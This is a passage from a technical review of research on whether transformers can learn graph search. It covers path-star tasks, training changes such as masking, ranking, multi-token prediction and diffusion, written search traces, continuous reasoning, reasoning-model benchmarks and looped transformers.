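Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch (GPT-Mini), the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. They trained each model on 200,000 problems of a single size, with 100 possible vertex labels. The table gives the percentage of new problems for which the model got the whole path right. The last two columns show GPT-2 Large after two changes to the training.

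| Graph | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | Earlier path tokens hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |

With ordinary training, all three models did about as well as guessing. To confirm that the models relied on the lookup, the researchers gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first vertex. The models followed that arm to its end about 96 to 100 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

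Writing the path backwards removes the choice of arm. The other change, teacherless training, replaces the path tokens in the input with copies of a dummy token, so the network must predict all five vertices from the graph and the question alone. GPT-2 Large learned the later vertices first, which is consistent with searching backwards from the goal. When the arms had 20 vertices, it could not fit even the training problems. With teacherless training, GPT-Mini learned only the smallest graph, and Mamba learned none.

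In another test, GPT-2 Large had to output only the first vertex of the path. This left no lookup to learn, but the model was still right only 50.2 per cent of the time on graphs with two arms of length five. The first choice is therefore hard to learn by itself, and the lookup does not directly stop the model from learning it. Training on the other tokens helps only when predicting them also requires some searching.

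### Changes that make the task learnable

In 2025, Frydenlund showed that ordinary decoder-only transformers, which use a causal mask and predict one token at a time, can learn the task after small changes. The tiny networks had eight layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of 64 numbers. Each started from random weights and trained on 100 million freshly generated problems. Without the changes, all 40 runs failed on graphs with two to five arms of five or seven vertices.

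Frydenlund then tried several remedies separately:

- **Ordered edges.** The list mixes the arms together but always puts an edge before the one that continues it. The network no longer needs separate routing rules for edges that come earlier and later.
- **Hidden tokens.** During training, a mask or a random vertex replaces some of the earlier path tokens.
- **Ranking the future.** At each step, the network also learns to rank all the vertices still to come.
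- **Trees.** Nine tenths of the training graphs are trees whose branches split again on the way to the goal. The test graphs are still stars.
- **Any vertex as the goal.** In training, the question may name any vertex of the arm, as in the comparison of fixed and streaming data described earlier.
- **Varied lengths.** The arms have between two vertices and a stated maximum, in both training and testing.

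The table shows how many of five runs exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. A dash means Frydenlund reports no such experiment.

| Change | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 7 | 2 arms of 9 | 2 arms of 12 | 5 arms of 5 | 5 arms of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Ordered edges | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tokens masked | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Tokens masked or replaced | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
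| Ranking the future | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Trees | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Any vertex as the goal | 5 | 5 | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Varied lengths, up to the one shown | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

All the changes except ranking keep next-token prediction and teacher forcing. Most stop working reliably at nine vertices per arm, or at fewer when the graph has five arms. Ranking works on the longest arms. It succeeded in three of five runs on graphs with two arms of 15 vertices, but in none on graphs with five arms of 12.

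Longer training might raise some of these limits. On five arms of 12, all five ranking runs were more than ten percentage points above chance when training ended, so they had begun to choose the right arm. There is less reason to think longer training would help masking on five arms of nine, where no run got that far above chance.

The ranking method adds an extra loss during training. With σᵢ(v) for the score that the network gives vertex v at step i, the extra loss includes the sum of

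max(0, 1 − σᵢ(rⱼ) + σᵢ(rₖ))

over all i ≤ j < k. A term is zero when the earlier vertex rⱼ scores at least 1 higher than the later vertex rₖ. Before the network writes A in the example, it should therefore rank A above B, B above C and C above G. Further terms put the vertices still to come above those in the other arm.

Learning the order of the future vertices seems to help on longer arms. When Frydenlund trained networks to predict these vertices as an unordered set, all five runs succeeded on a graph with two arms of length nine, but none did on a graph with two arms of length 12. When the networks were trained to rank the vertices, all five runs succeeded on both graphs.

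### How too much supervision can prevent learning

According to Frydenlund, these changes work because they give the network easier versions of the same search. In the example, if training hides A and B and asks for C, the network has to take one step back from G. If training hides A and asks for B, it has to take two, and predicting A takes three. A network can learn these searches in turn, extending what it already does.

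Ordinary teacher forcing removes the easier searches by revealing their answers. Once A is in the input, predicting B takes only a lookup. Frydenlund calls this supervision adulteration, meaning that extra information in the input spoils the training signal from the target tokens.

The other remedies restore easier searches in different ways. If the question names B as the goal, A is only one step back from it. Shorter arms also reduce the number of steps between the goal and A. Ranking requires the network to identify B, C and G before it has received any of the path beyond S. In the trees, the network writes out a dead-end branch before the branch with the goal, so at every split it has to work out which branch leads to the goal, starting from a vertex closer to the goal than S is.

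This account fits the evidence better than the lookup alone. The task becomes learnable when any vertex can be named as the goal and the length varies, even though the lookup remains fully available. Training only on the first vertex removes the lookup, but the model still fails to learn the task. Varying the number of arms between two and five, with the length fixed at five, makes the graphs more varied without shortening any search, and none of the 15 runs succeeded.

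Frydenlund does not formally define an easier version or explain why training needs one. The globality barrier of Abbe and colleagues may be the reason, but their theorem covers a different task, and Frydenlund's smallest graphs have only eight edges.

Another experiment suggests that the difficulty is following a chain of edges rather than choosing between arms. Before writing the path, networks had to list the first and last vertex of every arm. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. With four arms of length five, the networks could name the first vertex of an arm but not the last, even though only one route connected them. Frydenlund takes this as a reason to doubt that path-star graphs test planning at all.

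### The objective, the mask or the task

The causal mask causes some of the difficulty, since ordering the edges helps without changing the objective. Frydenlund found in 2024 that masked transformers learned graphs with two to five arms in every run if the question came first and the edge list kept each arm together and in order. That result is weak evidence of search, because the right first vertex is then always a fixed number of positions before the goal. The ordered edge lists in the 2025 experiments mix the arms, which prevents this shortcut.

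Ordering the edges and masking tokens seem to address separate problems. On graphs with five arms of length nine, training succeeded in three of five runs when both were used and in none with masking alone. Ordering alone had already failed on arms of length seven.

But removing the mask from the graph is not enough. In the 2024 experiments, Frydenlund also trained encoder-decoder transformers, which read the graph without a mask and then write the path from left to right. All 44 runs failed. Four succeeded after Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal. Frydenlund also wrote a solution for masked networks in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so expressivity is not what stops them.

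In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that next-token prediction can work. They trained masked decoders on at most 50 million new problems, and the decoders learned the original path-star task without hidden tokens, extra goals or a new order of edges. The decoders had 12 layers, six attention heads per layer and vectors of 384 numbers. The main change was to compute the loss on the graph description as well as the path. When they computed it on the path alone, learning was much slower or stalled.

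A random list of edges is partly predictable. If it already contains S → A, B → C and C → G, and both edges of the other arm's middle section, then A → B is a likely next edge. Predicting such edges requires the network to reconstruct the arms, which was hard for Frydenlund's networks. Trainin and colleagues also suggest that the extra loss makes the network represent the structure of the graph, though they have not established how this happens. Language models normally learn to predict all the text they train on, so this version is closer to pretraining than one with a loss on the answer alone.

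These results refute the broad claim that next-token prediction cannot teach this search. They do not rule out a weaker claim, which Bachmann and Nagarajan also make, that next-token prediction is less efficient than predicting several tokens in advance.

Researchers also disagree about how far the failure extends beyond graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels might learn to write a plausible resolution from the preceding text without learning to plan it, and would therefore produce arbitrary plot twists, but they did not test this on stories. Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded or at least very limited, because the path-star task is unusually free of easier cases. The original training graphs are all the same size, and the goal is always at the end of an arm.

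This is a good reason not to generalise from path-star graphs to ordinary text, and it helps to explain why Saparov and colleagues, whose generators mix short and long searches, succeeded with a loss on a single vertex. But Frydenlund did not test whether ordinary text contains suitable easier cases for every kind of planning.

### Parity as a path-star problem

Another possible source of difficulty is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Parity is very hard for transformers to learn. Frydenlund reports that Hu and colleagues showed in 2025 how to express it as a path-star problem in which the network predicts only the first vertex.

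One way to do this for three bits uses two arms of five vertices. After the start S, place the vertices in an upper row, U₁ to U₄, and a lower row, L₁ to L₄. Edges lead from S to U₁ and L₁, and the goal is U₄. Each bit then determines the next pair of edges:

- If bit i is 0, the edges stay in their rows: Uᵢ → Uᵢ₊₁ and Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁.
- If bit i is 1, they cross: Uᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁ and Lᵢ → Uᵢ₊₁.

For the bits 1, 0, 1, the path to the goal is S → U₁ → L₂ → L₃ → U₄. It crosses twice, so it begins and ends in the upper row. In general, the correct first vertex is U₁ if the number of ones is even and L₁ if it is odd. A network that could choose the first vertex correctly on every path-star graph could therefore compute parity.

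This shows that the general task is at least as hard as parity, but it does little to explain the failure on the smallest graphs, because a network could easily memorise the eight possible values of three bits. The path-star versions of these problems are harder to learn because the labels and the order of the edges also vary.

A function is sensitive if changing a small part of its input can change its output. Parity is an extreme case because flipping any single bit reverses the output. In 2024, Frydenlund conjectured that the path-star task is hard for a similar reason, since replacing G with T in the question changes the correct path while the graph stays the same.

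Frydenlund's own experiments give this conjecture little support. If dependence on a single token were the main problem, naming several vertices of the correct arm in the question should help more than naming one. But on graphs with two to five arms of seven vertices, 3 of 20 runs succeeded when the training questions named a random subset of the arm, compared with 12 of 20 when they named one random vertex. Frydenlund does not rule out the conjecture, because the random subsets may have added noise that cancelled out a benefit.

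### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the objective more directly. At every position, the network has k outputs, which predict the next k tokens from the same earlier text. The loss at position t is the average

−(1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m = 1 to k.

With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With k = 2, the network in the example must predict both A and B before it receives A. It cannot look up B by following an edge from A, so predicting B is a shorter search for it to learn.

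Huang, Zhou and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the curriculum experiments, tested multi-token prediction on star graphs with two arms of length five in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). With k = 2, their 16-million-parameter network reached 100 per cent accuracy after training on 500,000 problems, while next-token prediction stayed at 50 per cent for every size of training set. At test time, all the networks wrote one token at a time and used only the first output.

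The researchers also used binary trees in which every vertex on the path branches, so the preceding token never determines the next one. Next-token prediction improved with more data or a larger network, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Multi-token prediction therefore helps in some way besides blocking the lookup.

The gains vary widely between tasks. In 3-SAT, the network has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with next-token prediction to 28.2 per cent with two tokens and 87.5 per cent with seven. In Countdown, where the network combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent with seven tokens and hardly changed with two.

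To explain the gain on stars, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on two arms of three vertices. In one of their examples, the edges are 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, and the question names the goal, 0, and then the start, 3. The network should answer 6. It can do so as follows:

1. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it. The last position, which holds the start, receives the goal 0. The position of 0 in the edge 6 → 0 receives 6.
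2. In the second layer, the last position uses the goal to find the 0 in that edge, and copies the 6 stored there.

With two-token prediction, the second output is computed directly from the first layer and is trained to predict the goal. The goal is always the token just before the last one, so gradient descent trains the first layer to copy the preceding token. The second layer then only has to learn to match the two zeros. With next-token prediction alone, the first layer's gradient passes through a second layer that initially weights all positions equally. Huang and colleagues prove that this gradient moves attention away from the preceding token.

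The proof simplifies the analysis by assuming that the weights start at zero and the two layers are trained one after the other. Its negative result is also hard to extend to ordinary transformers. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected arms of three vertices to be learnable, because the answer is the vertex before the goal. When Frydenlund mixed arms of two to five vertices, all 20 runs with next-token prediction succeeded, although some of those graphs were easier because the goal was next to the start.

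### Filling in the path from the goal

A discrete diffusion model can generate tokens in any order, not just from left to right. In training, it learns to restore randomly masked tokens using the tokens on both sides. To generate a path, it starts with every vertex masked and fills them in over several steps, beginning with those that are easiest to predict.

Trainin and colleagues compared diffusion models with masked decoders that had nearly the same architecture, using ten runs for each graph. Both learned the task, but as the graphs got larger, the number of training problems needed grew much faster for the decoders. When the diffusion models filled in one vertex at a time, they usually began next to the goal and worked back to the start. In the example, they would fill in C, then B, then A, and each step needs only the edge leading into the next vertex on the path.

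Three variants of the task support this explanation. The diffusion model's advantage in training requirements disappeared when both kinds of model wrote the path backwards, when the input supplied the first choice, and when both had to predict only the first vertex after the start. In the last variant, the diffusion model had no other path vertices to fill in first.

The decoders' accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. The first coincided with the diffusion models' only jump. Trainin and colleagues infer that both kinds of model had by then learned to follow single edges, which was all the diffusion models needed, and that the decoders still had to learn to combine edges. The decoders' internal vectors also contained more information about each vertex's distance from the start.

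The unmasked networks that Frydenlund trained in 2024 to fill in hidden vertices could also have worked backwards in this way, but they did not appear to. The successful ones produced the whole path as accurately in one step as in several. The two sets of experiments differ in network size, supply of data and the tokens included in the loss, so it is unclear why the later models used the easier order.

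Diffusion models can adapt the order in which they fill in the path to the graph. On graphs that branch at both the start and the goal, they began with a vertex in the middle of the path and worked outwards. But Trainin and colleagues do not conclude that diffusion models are better at looking ahead, because on stars the models avoid the search by exploiting the fact that each step back has only one possible result. In Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs, some vertices have several parents, so a step back can have several possible results. Trainin and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion keeps its advantage when a problem is equally ambiguous in both directions.

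## Letting the model write out its search

When a model writes out its search, including wrong turns, each new token has to supply only one move. That move depends on the current vertex, its outgoing edges and the vertices already visited, so a fixed number of layers should be enough no matter how far away the goal is. In contrast, the best constructions for searching in a single forward pass need more layers as the distance grows.

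Saparov and colleagues tested whether writing out steps would help their networks with the larger graphs they had failed to learn. They tried two formats, depth-first search and selection-inference.

### Depth-first search and selection-inference

In the depth-first version, the input contains the graph and a list of the vertices visited so far, and the network predicts the next one. The list doesn't record backtracking. In the Alice graph, the entry after "mammal, fur, sheds" is "warm-blooded", so the network has to go back past two vertices to find a new branch, which is a backtrack distance of two. Any vertex that a valid depth-first search could visit next counts as correct.

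Searching a random graph rarely requires a long backtrack, so the researchers built graphs that require backtracking a chosen distance B. They placed the vertices in a row with all edges pointing right, and had the search start to the left of the last B vertices and then visit them. No edge leads from those vertices back to the others, so the search has to return to the start and take another branch. As described, the answer is an unvisited child of the start in every example. A network could learn to pick such a child without learning to retrace its steps through several levels.

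Networks with three layers learned this task at every graph size tested, which suggests that a fixed depth is enough. But learning still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger networks needed fewer examples than smaller ones but far more computation in total, because they used much more on each example.

The researchers trained a seven-layer network on 746 million examples with random amounts of blank padding between the visited vertices. It backtracked over long distances more reliably than a network trained without the padding. A likely reason is that padding spreads a short list over many positions, so the network trains on gaps that otherwise occur only in long lists. Padding does not address the problem of graph size, because networks performed poorly on larger graphs even in experiments that included every backtrack distance equally often.

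Selection-inference splits each move into two questions. Suppose the search has followed the edges from "mammal" to "fur" and from "fur" to "sheds". The selection question is which visited vertex still has an unvisited child, and the answer is "mammal". The inference question is which child of "mammal" is unvisited, and the answer is "warm-blooded". Neither answer depends on the goal, because repeating the two steps eventually leads to every vertex reachable from the start.

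Four-layer networks again had more trouble as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger did not help on graphs of up to 45 vertices. The networks did well at selection but poorly at inference on large graphs. This is surprising, since selecting a vertex properly means checking that it has an unvisited child, and naming that child seems no harder. Selection may be easier to guess, because the candidates are only the visited vertices and several may qualify, while the unvisited child could be almost any other vertex in the graph.

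### What one written move requires

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, by Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi (November 2026), gives computer-checked proofs of how large a transformer must be to make such moves. Size here means representation size, which is heads × width × bits of precision, or roughly the amount of information one attention layer can deliver to a single position.

In the simplest move, exactly one edge leaves the current vertex and the network has to name the vertex it leads to. To do this with only one layer, the network needs a representation size that grows at least in proportion to the number of edges. In a dense graph with N vertices, that is on the order of N².

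The proof uses the network to send a message. A sender has M bits, and a receiver wants to read one of them, but the sender does not know which. A single message that works for every choice must contain about M bits. The sender can encode each bit in the target of one of M edges, and the receiver can select a bit by changing the source of its edge to the current vertex. If the network outputs the right target, the receiver learns the bit. The information that the last position collects from the targets therefore serves as the message, so it must contain about M bits.

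Before any copying, the position of the 3 in the edge 8 3 does not hold the 8. The last position therefore cannot pick out the target whose source is 8 and has to collect information about all the targets at once.

A second layer solves this problem. The first layer copies each token into the next position, so the position of the 3 also holds the 8. The second layer has two heads, and here the written trace includes the steps back:

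- **The forward head** finds the edges that leave the current vertex and adds c₁ to the score of each target. It subtracts c₁ for every time a vertex already appears in the trace, and the network replaces negative totals with zero.
- **The backtracking head** looks at earlier moves into and out of the current vertex. It adds c₂ to the vertex each incoming move came from and subtracts c₂ from the vertex each outgoing move went to.

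Since c₁ is larger than c₂, an unvisited child always has the highest score if there is one. Suppose the trace is "mammal, fur, sheds, fur". The only child of "fur" is "sheds", which the search has visited, so the forward head gives it c₁ − c₁ = 0. The backtracking head also gives "sheds" zero, because the move to it and the return from it cancel. "Mammal" then has the highest score, c₂, so the search goes back there. At "mammal", the unvisited child "warm-blooded" gets c₁, and the search moves there next.

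This network needs a representation size of order N log N. That is close to the minimum, because recording which of N vertices the search has visited takes N bits. Its advantage over a one-layer network is large only on dense graphs. The balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues have about as many edges as vertices, so the lower bound for one layer would grow only in proportion to N. The weight matrices have on the order of N² entries in both cases, so the result does not mean that two layers need fewer parameters.

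With k ≥ 3 layers, the network can also look ahead L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps before each move. It checks whether any unvisited child of the current vertex is within L − 1 edges of the goal. If so, it moves to such a child, and otherwise it continues with ordinary depth-first search. Suppose two arms of ten edges each leave the start vertex, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The correct first vertex is then nine edges from the goal. Six layers give L = 9, so the check reaches only eight edges and misses the goal. The network then chooses an arm without information about where the goal is, and a wrong choice adds 20 moves, ten out and ten back. With seven layers, L is 17 and the network takes the correct arm immediately.

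Looking ahead does not guarantee the shortest path. If several children are within range of the goal, the network takes the one with the lowest number, even if another is closer.

### Whether training finds these moves

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer network can learn depth-first search from examples, and that the learned search works on every directed graph with N vertices. The training examples all use the same graph, with its vertices renumbered at random. In this graph, a chain of three edges leads to a hub with several dead-end children. The search enters the hub, visits each child and returns, then goes back up the chain, so every training trace includes both forward moves and backtracking.

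In an experiment with 16 vertices, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs. The last situations it learned took about 500 times as long as the rest. In these, the current vertex had an edge back to the vertex the search had come from.

The theorem leaves out much of what ordinary training has to do. The first layer already copies each token to the next position, and the second layer already has two heads with fixed rules for what to copy. Training only adjusts which positions those heads attend to. If the starting values are all equal, the backtracking head may never begin to learn.

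These assumptions help reconcile the theorem with the failures Saparov and colleagues observed. Their networks had more layers than the construction needs, so they probably didn't fail for lack of expressivity, but they had to learn every part of it from random weights. Their depth-first format also makes each move harder. Because it leaves out the backtracking steps, the network may have to find a vertex much earlier in the list and choose its next child in one forward pass. When the trace includes those steps, the network only has to find the previous vertex on the current path.

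But the format cannot fully explain the difficulty. Answering the inference question takes almost exactly the computation that the forward head performs, yet the question was still hard for networks on large graphs. Training a network on the same selection-inference problems with the copying layer already in place would show how much of the difficulty lies in learning that layer.

Reinforcement learning can teach search without any example traces. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study an agent in a tree it cannot see. At each vertex, the agent observes only the vertex's identity and whether the vertex is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move to any of k children or to the parent. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and an episode ends if it repeats an action at the same vertex.

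The simplified transformer again divides the work between two heads. One identifies the children the agent has already tried at the current vertex and lowers their scores. The other raises the score for going up at a wrong leaf and lowers it at an internal vertex. Once the agent has tried every child, every downward move scores lower than going up, so the agent goes up.

Training begins with trees of depth 1, where the goal is a child of the root. The agent learns to return from a wrong leaf and try another child, but on trees of depth l its success rate is at most of order 1/kˡ⁻¹. It has never needed to leave an internal vertex after trying all its children, because the only internal vertex it has seen is the root. It learns to do this from trees of depth 2. Yang and colleagues prove that the trained agent then succeeds almost every time on deeper trees, up to any depth chosen in advance.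 In experiments with three children per vertex, agents trained at depths 1 and 2 also searched trees of depth 3 and 4.

But deeper trees require more moves, so each move has to be more reliable, and the proof's bound on the number of training steps at depth 2 grows in proportion to kᴸ. With three children per vertex, the bound triples with each additional level of target depth. Trees also avoid a difficulty of general graphs, where two branches can lead to the same vertex and the search has to recognise that it has already been there.

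### Longer traces can be easier to learn

Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, found that the most efficient written searches were not the best ones for a model to learn from in a shortest-path task. Their graphs had up to seven layers of vertices, with edges of different weights leading from one layer to the next. A three-layer transformer with 28.5 million parameters had to find the path with the lowest total weight. Without written steps, it did not learn to solve the larger graphs.

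Each step of a trace stated a partial path and its cost. The researchers varied the order of these steps. The efficient order finishes one layer before starting the next. A depth-first order keeps extending the latest path, so it must revise earlier results when it finds a lower-cost route to a vertex.

| Order of exploration | Average steps | Accuracy with the same number of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
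| Layer by layer | 33 | Second |
| Random | 43 | Lowest |
| Depth-first | 58 | Highest |

The depth-first model did best, even though its traces were longer and its training data therefore held about a third fewer graphs. Its lead was larger when both models trained on the same number of graphs.

Length alone does not explain the result. When Alberghi and colleagues repeated every step of the layer-by-layer traces, making them longer than the depth-first ones, accuracy fell slightly. Random repetition did more harm. When the model always wrote its most probable next token, it often got stuck in loops, averaging 231 steps and finding the cheapest path 18 per cent of the time. Sampling from its predicted probabilities reduced the average to 74 steps and raised the success rate to 81 per cent.

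The researchers suggest that depth-first traces are easier to predict because each step usually continues the previous one. Models trained on these traces did assign higher probabilities to the tokens they wrote. But part of this difference may arise because the program chose at random among partial paths of the same length, and such ties should be more common when the search goes layer by layer. Using a fixed order within each layer would show whether depth-first search is easier to learn or the layer-by-layer traces were just more random.

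### One vector for several vertices

A written token names one vertex, so a written search has to explore branches one after another. In a continuous chain of thought, the model avoids this restriction by feeding the vector from its last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a vector can hold a set of vertices at once.

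Give each vertex v its own vector uᵥ, at right angles to all the others and of length 1. Let V_c be the set of vertices within c steps of the start. In their two-layer construction, the vector after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ uᵥ, summed over all v in V_c.

The first layer copies both ends of each edge to the position of the token that marks the edge. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every edge whose source is in its set and adds their targets. The feed-forward network then removes small unwanted contributions and gives all the vertices equal weight.

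In the Alice graph, the vector begins as "mammal". After one step it is an equal mixture of "mammal", "warm-blooded" and "fur", and after two steps it also includes "can shiver" and "sheds". The task is to say which of two candidates the start can reach. If the candidates are "can shiver" and "bird", "can shiver" scores 1/√5, or about 0.45, when matched against the vector, and "bird" scores zero.

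This is breadth-first search with one round per step, so searching a graph of diameter D takes about D steps. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best earlier result for a fixed-depth transformer that writes ordinary tokens, which needed on the order of n² steps for n vertices. Nobody had proved that it takes that many, and the two-layer construction of Ma and Sojoudi needs far fewer. A depth-first search follows each edge of its search tree at most twice, so writing it out takes at most 2(n − 1) moves. Continuous steps still have a large advantage on graphs with many short branches, but little on a single long chain. The vectors also need more dimensions as the number of vertices grows, since each vertex needs its own direction.

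Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on reachability problems that took three or four steps. It was almost always right with continuous steps, but only about 75 per cent of the time with written steps or none at all. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A 12-layer network with written steps reached 83 per cent. The written version was trained on traces that contained only the correct path, so it had to choose the right branch at each step without exploring. The experiment therefore does not compare continuous steps with a written depth-first search.

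The trained network's internal vectors resembled those in the construction. At the first step, attention to edges leaving reachable vertices averaged 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. The network also gave more weight to the most recently reached vertices and, among those, to the ones on the correct path. Why it gave extra weight to the correct path is still unclear. Its training targets always came from that path, which could explain this, but when the researchers replaced them with random vertices at the same distance from the start, the network was equally accurate and developed a similar weighting.

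*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares the internal states of such models with two possible searches, one forwards from the start and one backwards from both candidates. The forward search keeps only the vertices at the end of a path of exactly d edges, not every vertex reached so far. The comparison uses correlations, which can show that the states resemble a search but not that the model's answer depends on the resemblance.

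### Reasoning models on large graphs

Large reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning on many kinds of problems. Rameshkumar and colleagues asked models for the full path on the hard graphs of the older NLGraph benchmark, where the goal is usually close to the start. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 were right 99 and 96 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which do not have this training, scored 75 and 79 per cent.

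The researchers then built DeepRD, a set of 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches at the start. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly to zero at some point. For the reasoning models, this happened at larger lookaheads, roughly 100 to 200, though more branches brought the drop sooner. The full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10 per cent with two branches and zero with more. Each combination of lookahead and branches had ten graphs, so 10 per cent is one correct answer.

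When the same problems were written as English rules and the models had to give only the next step, accuracy began to collapse at smaller lookaheads, between 10 and 64. It then settled near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the accuracy expected from guessing.

Length limits do not fully explain the models' failures, since R1 and o3-mini rarely reached theirs and tended to write less as the lookahead increased. Choosing between branches is also only part of the difficulty. On graphs that consisted of one chain, accuracy was higher but still dropped at large depths. When the chain's edges were listed in order, all the models were nearly perfect, so much of the difficulty seems to come from finding the next edge in a long, shuffled list.

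R1's written reasoning supports this. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, on graphs with three branches and lookaheads of at least 300. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked an edge it needed partway through the search, and in the other five it missed an edge leaving the start. The remaining steps were mostly consistent, but R1 had already lost the correct branch. In another 20 traces, all ending in a wrong path, R1 invented an edge in 16.

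Even rare mistakes of this kind could ruin a long search. A model that overlooks an edge in 1 per cent of lookups would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 lookups without a miss, and a 5 per cent chance of completing 300. Saparov and colleagues' networks had trouble with the same operation when they had to name an unvisited child in a large graph.

Most searches in real data are much shorter than this. In the large knowledge graphs that Rameshkumar and colleagues examined, a lookahead of 100 is at about the 99th percentile. But half of the mathematical proofs in their sample had more than 16 lines, and the models' accuracy on the English version of DeepRD was already falling at that depth. This comparison is rough because the number of lines in a proof is only a proxy for lookahead.

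Newer models have improved, but tests from 2026 still find that accuracy falls as problems grow:

- In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.78 on exploration problems with 31 to 50 vertices, by the stricter of two measures. With 121 to 160 vertices, it scored 0.19.
- *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a richer logic with four branches and proofs of 4 to 32 steps. All six models tested became less accurate with depth, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.5. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on these problems by reinforcement learning, still scored 40 per cent at 28 steps. Only Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 100 times larger, matched it.
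- *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests long inputs taken from real-world graphs. On one set of reachability questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 73 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 60 per cent, with both set to low reasoning effort.

None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026 at full effort, and the tests differ too much from DeepRD to show how far the limits measured there have moved.

How much a model has to write also depends on how far ahead it can look before each step. Xu and colleagues measured this lookahead in GPT-5.4 by giving it star graphs and allowing no written reasoning. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.90 when the arms had a depth of 3 and at least 0.78 at a depth of 4. At a depth of 6 it scored no more than 0.23, and at 8 it did no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues trained a small model in stages to look much further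 ahead. That ability could in principle save a reasoning model many wrong turns, but they measured only answers given without written steps.

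## Repeating layers and passing messages along edges

A looped transformer can do more computation without generating any text, because its block of layers can run any number of times. The number of parameters stays the same, and the user can increase the number of loops after training.

Reachability suits repeated layers because the same operation works at every distance. Merging two paths of eight edges is the same step as merging two single edges, so Merrill and Sabharwal could build their network by repeating one pair of layers. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so training has to find the merging step again for each one. The six-layer networks of Saparov and colleagues managed this only partly, since many of their merges were smaller than they could have been. A looped transformer has to learn the step only once, and in principle it can handle a larger graph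 by running for more loops.

### A construction that tolerates extra loops

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, present looped language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They also construct, by hand, a one-layer looped transformer that solves reachability. Each of the n vertices has a token that stores a list of vertices it can reach, beginning with itself and its direct successors. One loop works as follows:

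1. Each token attends to the vertices on its list and collects their lists.
2. A threshold turns every collected entry above 1/(2n) into a 1 and every other entry into a 0. Softmax always gives a little attention to vertices that are not on the list, but here their total is at most 1/(4n), while each vertex on the list gets at least 1/n. The threshold therefore removes only the false entries.
3. The feed-forward network adds any edges that the weights themselves store, and a second threshold cleans up the result.

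If D is the largest distance in the graph, every list is complete after 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops. The ten-vertex chain takes five loops. Extra loops do no harm, because joining complete lists adds nothing to them.

The construction needs vectors of 2n entries, attention without a causal mask, and an input in which each token already lists its vertex's neighbours. It also replaces the usual normalisation with a hard threshold. The result covers only what the architecture can express.

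Trained looped transformers do need few loops on random graphs. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports yes-or-no accuracies on graphs of 32 vertices, where about half of the questions concern a connected pair:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 loops | 80.8% |
| 4 loops | 95.8% |
| 6 or 8 loops | 99.0% |
| 8 written steps | 81.0% |
| 32 written steps | 88.2% |
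| 64 written steps | 100% |

The lowest figures are weak evidence of search. At this density, about 18 per cent of vertices have no edges, so a rule that answers "yes" unless one of the two vertices is isolated would score a little over 80 per cent. The improvement from two loops to six is better evidence. The number of loops needed for high accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the graph's size, as the theory predicts.

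### What training does to a looped block

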